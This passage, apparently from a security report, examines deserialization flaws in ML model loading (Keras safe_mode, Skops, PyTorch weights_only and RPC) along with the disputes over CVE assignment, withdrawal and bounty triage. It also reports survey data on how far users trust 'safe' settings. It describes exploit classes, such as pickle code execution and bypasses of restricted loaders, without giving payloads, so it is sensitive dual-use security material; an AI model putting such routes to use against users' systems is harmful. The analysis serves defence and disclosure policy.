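The third, CVE-2025-54886, resembled the `.h5` problem. When Skops generated a model's description page, it silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in Skops's own format. Since version 0.13.0, users must explicitly allow this. The researchers reported all three vulnerabilities through GitHub's private advisories, not huntr.

Google's security team told the researchers that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". The history of Keras supports at least the weaker claim that a list of permitted layers is only as safe as the most powerful layer on it. Each fix closed a real route of attack, and loading a `.keras` file is harder to exploit now than in version 3.8, but Keras has layers that load other programs. ONNX avoids this by leaving such operations out of the format.

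Fixes also help only the people who install them. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release, but the next two, 2.15.0 (1.1 million downloads) and 2.13.1 (900,000), dated from 2023.

### How far users trust the word "safe"

The Milan researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without mentioning that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the 14 questions, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three specialised in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and the rest in related fields.

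Participants saw four short scripts that load a shared model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. One script in each pair had the trust setting on and the other had it off. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running each script, from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

| | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
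| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

The researchers compared each person's paired ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the changes lean consistently in one direction. Chance would very rarely produce a shift as consistent as the one for Keras (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹). The shift for PyTorch was weaker, but chance was still unlikely to produce it (p = 0.0054). The effect sizes were 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch, out of a maximum of 1.

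Some of that extra comfort is justified, since `safe_mode=True` does block stored Lambda code. The more worrying result is that only eight participants still saw any risk in Keras, and four of them were cybersecurity specialists. Of the 44 non-specialists, 40 (about 91%) did not regard code execution as a concern with safe mode on.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from the name. The larger shift for Keras fits the idea that "safe" reassures people more than "weights only". But the researchers also told participants that the second PyTorch script required separate model code, which they acknowledge could have made participants more cautious. Participants also saw both versions of each script, and the contrast may have exaggerated the effect. The study had 53 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what users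 in general believe.

Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a site with built-in security scanners, such as Hugging Face. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their own test files there several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" and marked Keras models as "Unsafe" when they contained a Lambda layer that did nothing.

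## PyTorch and the dispute over loading that is unsafe by design

Google's security team and the Keras developers disagreed about whether users should rely on safe mode at all. PyTorch's maintainers and security researchers have had a similar disagreement over functions that are unsafe by design. The documentation says these functions can run code from their input, so the maintainers don't consider that behavior a bug. In the best-known case, huntr gave a finding the highest possible severity score, then withdrew the CVE four months after publishing it.

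### A remote call that could run any function

Engineers often spread the training of a large model over several machines. PyTorch's `torch.distributed.rpc` framework lets one machine run a function on another (a remote procedure call, or RPC). A worker machine packs the function and its inputs into one object, converts it to bytes and sends them to the master, the machine that started the training. The master deserializes the bytes and runs the function.

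In April 2024 a researcher reported to huntr that the master did not check which function it had received, so a worker could send one of Python's built-in functions for running arbitrary code and the master would run it. The researcher earned $1,500, Arghire reported in *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. Huntr published the finding on 6 June as CVE-2024-5480, with a CVSS score of 10.0.

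faster.cz's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), a copy of the CVE record, preserves the entries behind that score. They match huntr's entries for the Transformer-XL tokenizer flaw, except that the victim doesn't have to do anything (UI:N). This difference raises the figure for ease of attack from 2.84 to 3.89. Adding 6.05 for damage and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.7, which the formula caps at 10.

Huntr withdrew the CVE on 2 October 2024. The NVD notice gives no reason, but PyTorch had disputed the finding, and its *Security Policy* describes the same behaviour as normal. The policy says distributed features "are intended for internal communication only". For performance reasons, they don't check who is connecting or encrypt messages, and they run whatever work arrives, so anyone with access to the network can run code with the permissions of the person running PyTorch. The policy also says that "Pytorch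 models are programs", so running a stranger's model is equivalent to running a stranger's code. PyTorch does not count either danger as a vulnerability.

It is unclear whether PyTorch had published its warning about distributed features by 12 April 2024, the date of the report. The security policy supplied with version 1.13.1 in December 2022, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and mentioned neither models nor distributed training. The warning was in the policy by the time PyTorch made a later change, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, but that change is undated. A footnote in the section on untrusted models cites a paper from January 2024, but PyTorch may have written that section at a different time from the warning. If the warning came before the report, the researcher reported something that PyTorch had already disclosed; otherwise, the researcher had found a real danger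 that the policy did not mention.

### The same framework, reported again

CVE-2024-7804 also came through huntr and concerns RPC, but it places the missing check slightly earlier, when the master deserializes the object. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) is dated 20 March 2025, more than five months after huntr withdrew the previous CVE. The page now marks the advisory as withdrawn "because it describes known functionality of PyTorch", but it still shows a score of 9.8, and withdrawing an advisory does not cancel the CVE.

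CVE-2024-48063 concerns `RemoteModule`, which lets a program place part of a model on another machine. It doesn't seem to have come through huntr, since Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* links to a write-up published elsewhere. Debian, a Linux distribution, asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, to reject the CVE. The CVE still exists, with a note that several parties dispute it because PyTorch intends the reported behaviour. Debian calls it a non-issue and lists no fixed version, while OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists 2.5.0 as the fixed version.

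### When the recommended protection failed

PyTorch responded very differently when a researcher bypassed `weights_only`. Ji'an Zhou (not the Peng Zhou who found the Transformers pickle flaws) showed that a model file could still run code when loaded with `weights_only=True`. The report went through GitHub, not huntr. In GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), Ji'an Zhou explains that this mattered because PyTorch's documentation called the setting safe, so people who knew pickle was dangerous relied on it.

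The advisory doesn't explain which check failed. PyTorch accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0. GitHub assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32434, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists a score of 9.3.

PyTorch fixed another flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, in 2026. According to GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), which also credits Ji'an Zhou, the loader did not check that instructions for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary, or that a file contained as much data as it declared. Either omission could lead to memory corruption and might let an attacker run code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists version 2.10.0 as the fix.

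Alexander Lent (2026) wrote on Red Hat's bug tracker that any such flaw is a real security issue because "it's supposed to be a safe function". PyTorch evidently agreed, even though it now concedes in its documentation that a malicious file might corrupt memory despite the setting. So PyTorch may treat a flaw as a bug even when its documentation warns about it.

### Does a vulnerability have to break a promise?

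PyTorch's decisions fit the view that a vulnerability is a flaw that breaks a security promise, although it has not formally set out this reasoning. PyTorch does not promise in its documentation that distributed training is safe on an open network, or that unrestricted pickle loading is safe with a stranger's file. On that view, a report that code runs in either situation describes a feature. The same reasoning explains why PyTorch fixed the `weights_only` flaws, since it had recommended that setting as a protection.

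There are good reasons to accept the premise about promises. RPC exists to run functions on other machines, and if running code were enough to make something a vulnerability, Python itself would be one. Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024) advised users to permit only known, safe functions. That would reduce the damage, but programmers use RPC to send their own functions, so they would have to maintain a list for every program. Strangers could still connect and call any function on the list.

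But the premise also lets maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability by choosing what to promise. For example, until version 2.6 in January 2025, PyTorch's function for loading saved files, `torch.load`, used the restricted loader only when the programmer asked for it. The simplest call therefore used the dangerous loader. PyTorch chose that default, which broke no written promise but exposed the people least likely to know about the option.

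PyTorch eventually made `weights_only=True` the default in the same release that fixed CVE-2025-32434, although the restricted loader also refuses some legitimate models. The change shows that PyTorch could do more than warn people, but it doesn't prove that the old default was a vulnerability. In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation took on safetensors as a hosted project, as Mitchell reported in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models* (2026). The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, acknowledges that earlier pickle formats let people put untrusted code in model files.

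The other premise, that the documentation makes no promise, assumes that people learn what to expect from documentation, but many don't. In the Milan researchers' survey, 25 of 53 participants did not raise arbitrary code execution as a concern even when a script set `weights_only=False`. PyTorch's manual page for `torch.load` warned about pickle and told people to load only data they trusted, and a 2021 change, *Add pickle security warning to package docs*, put a warning on the page for `torch.package`, a separate tool. But a programmer can copy a call to `torch.load` from somebody else's code without opening either page.

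This objection is weaker against RPC. The name describes running a function on another machine, while "load" sounds like reading data. It is also reasonable to expect engineers who connect several machines for training to find out who else can reach those machines.

Documentation helps least when a call hides the danger, as `RagRetriever` did by fetching pickles from a second repository. In March 2026 a user of the vulnerability database VulDB described a similar problem in `torch.export.load`, which opens PyTorch's newer `.pt2` files. According to *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026), the function had no option to require restricted loading and could switch to unrestricted pickle if the file specified it or if an earlier attempt to load the file had failed.

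Under PyTorch's policy, people should never load an untrusted file with `weights_only=False`. They can't follow that advice if the function sets that option for them. The maintainers' argument fails here because a disclaimer is only useful if people can tell when it applies. The complaint became CVE-2026-4538, which did not come through huntr. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* records that the project had learned of the problem through a proposed code change and had not yet responded.

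### What false alarms cost

Someone could accept the maintainers' argument and still want a CVE as a warning. CERT/CC took roughly this view of Keras's Lambda layers, where a CVE gave people a reason to install a version with a protection. PyTorch's RPC framework had no such version, but CVE-2024-5480 led people to look for one.

Its description listed versions before 2.2.2 as affected. Salvatore Bonaccorso of Debian filed a bug of "grave" severity in June 2024 but could not find the supposed fix in PyTorch's code. He closed the bug in October as a "non-issue", citing PyTorch's policy (Bonaccorso, 2024, *Bug#1072969*). Meanwhile, the security company AhnLab had told users to install an update (*PyTorch's torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory*). The University of California, San Francisco, passed huntr's warning on to its staff in *Critical Vulnerability in PyTorch*.

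Withdrawing the CVE didn't remove all these copies. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user reported upgrading from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because the Black Duck security scanner had flagged PyTorch, but the scanner flagged the new version too. PyTorch's maintainers replied that the CVE had been withdrawn and that the user could keep using PyTorch in a trusted environment. The user forwarded this to the team running the scanner, and the team removed the flag. Red Hat's record, *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch* (Benatto, 2024), was still open at its last edit in November 2025 and still listed 2.2.2 as the fixed version.

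Such a false alarm can also leave people less safe. Someone whose training machines accept connections from strangers might upgrade to the "fixed" version and stop worrying, even though the machines would still run anything sent to them. That person needs to close the network to outsiders. A CVE could have included that advice, but many tools reduce a CVE to a version number and a score.

### Which pickle reports huntr accepted

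Under its guidelines, huntr would usually mark a report as informative if a library on the user's own machine loaded pickle files. It made an exception for libraries with built-in networking, such as a web server, if remote users could upload a pickle and run code. The decision depended on how the file arrived, which also explains why huntr changed its mind about Peng Zhou's Transformers report.

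The RPC finding seems to fall under the exception, since the bytes arrive over a network. But huntr's rule doesn't take into account whether the maintainers intended strangers to have access to that network, and the dispute with PyTorch was entirely about that. Huntr usually deferred to maintainers over CVEs, partly because many maintainers are volunteers working alone or in small teams.

Huntr treated pickle differently in its model file programme, so the label "informative" did not mean that huntr saw no value in pickle attacks. Huntr's *Don't Trust Your Model* uses a malicious PyTorch pickle as its example of a model file vulnerability and calls such flaws "a gold mine" for researchers. It advertises up to $3,000 for a valid finding in one place and $4,000 in another, well above the $1,500 limit for pickle that huntr listed in March 2026. The two programmes may have served different purposes,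 since a new kind of malicious file is useful to a company that sells security products even if the library's maintainers have nothing to fix.

The May 2026 list of Transformers reports shows how huntr applies the rule. Of the 51 visible reports, 19 have `torch.load` in their titles. Huntr marked ten of these informative and six duplicate, and the other three were "self closed". At least 16 of the 19 concern conversion scripts, which convert a model from its original developer's format to one that Transformers can use. Users choose which file to run such a script on, so these reports fit huntr's description of a local library that loads pickles.

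PyTorch's new default further weakens some of these reports. Seven of the titles describe a script that doesn't use `weights_only=True`. If the script leaves the setting out, PyTorch 2.6 and later restrict loading by default. Three other titles describe scripts that set `weights_only=False`, which overrides the new default. Those scripts could still run code from a malicious file, whatever label huntr gave the report.

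The list also gives some idea of the work of reviewing reports. One account filed ten of the 51 reports, all dated 18 March, and several describe the same few scripts. Even at Hugging Face, which has paid staff, somebody has to read each report to find out whether it contains anything new. Sorting them quickly can also lead to mistakes, as when huntr's automated triage wrongly closed Pluto Security's report as a duplicate.

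None of this gives a rejection rate, because any valid report about a conversion script from the same weeks would normally still have been private.

### A CVE after two refusals

A bounty programme's refusal did not always prevent a CVE. In September 2025 Michael DePlante of Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-buying programme run by the security company Trend Micro, found that Transformers could run code from a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) for Megatron-GPT2, a language model. Transformers did not validate the data before deserializing it. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists the finding as ZDI-25-1141, with a score of 7.8.

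Zero Day Initiative first sent the finding to an outside bounty programme, which rejected it as out of scope eight days later. The notice doesn't name the programme, which may or may not have been huntr. Zero Day Initiative then wrote to Hugging Face, which replied in October that it would make no changes and closed the report as informative. Zero Day Initiative published the finding on 18 December. The CVE Program's record shows that Zero Day Initiative, which can assign CVEs itself, assigned the finding CVE-2025-14924.

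Other companies then had to deal with a flaw that Hugging Face had declined to fix. The Vulners database links Zero Day Initiative's notice to IBM security bulletins for two products. One bulletin lists the flaw by its CVE number because the product includes Transformers.

Hugging Face did fix a similar checkpoint flaw in PyTorch Image Models, its library of image-analysis models. DePlante reported the flaw in February 2026, and Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) lists version 1.0.26 as the fix. Neither notice explains why the company treated the two cases differently.

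The same dispute may soon arise over eight newer CVEs in various PyTorch loading functions, which Debian lists as CVE-2026-136426 to CVE-2026-136433. Debian had not fixed any of them in its current packages. Four concern deserialization, including one in `load_state_dict_from_url`, which downloads a model's weights from a web address. Debian's list doesn't show who reported them or whether PyTorch considers them vulnerabilities.
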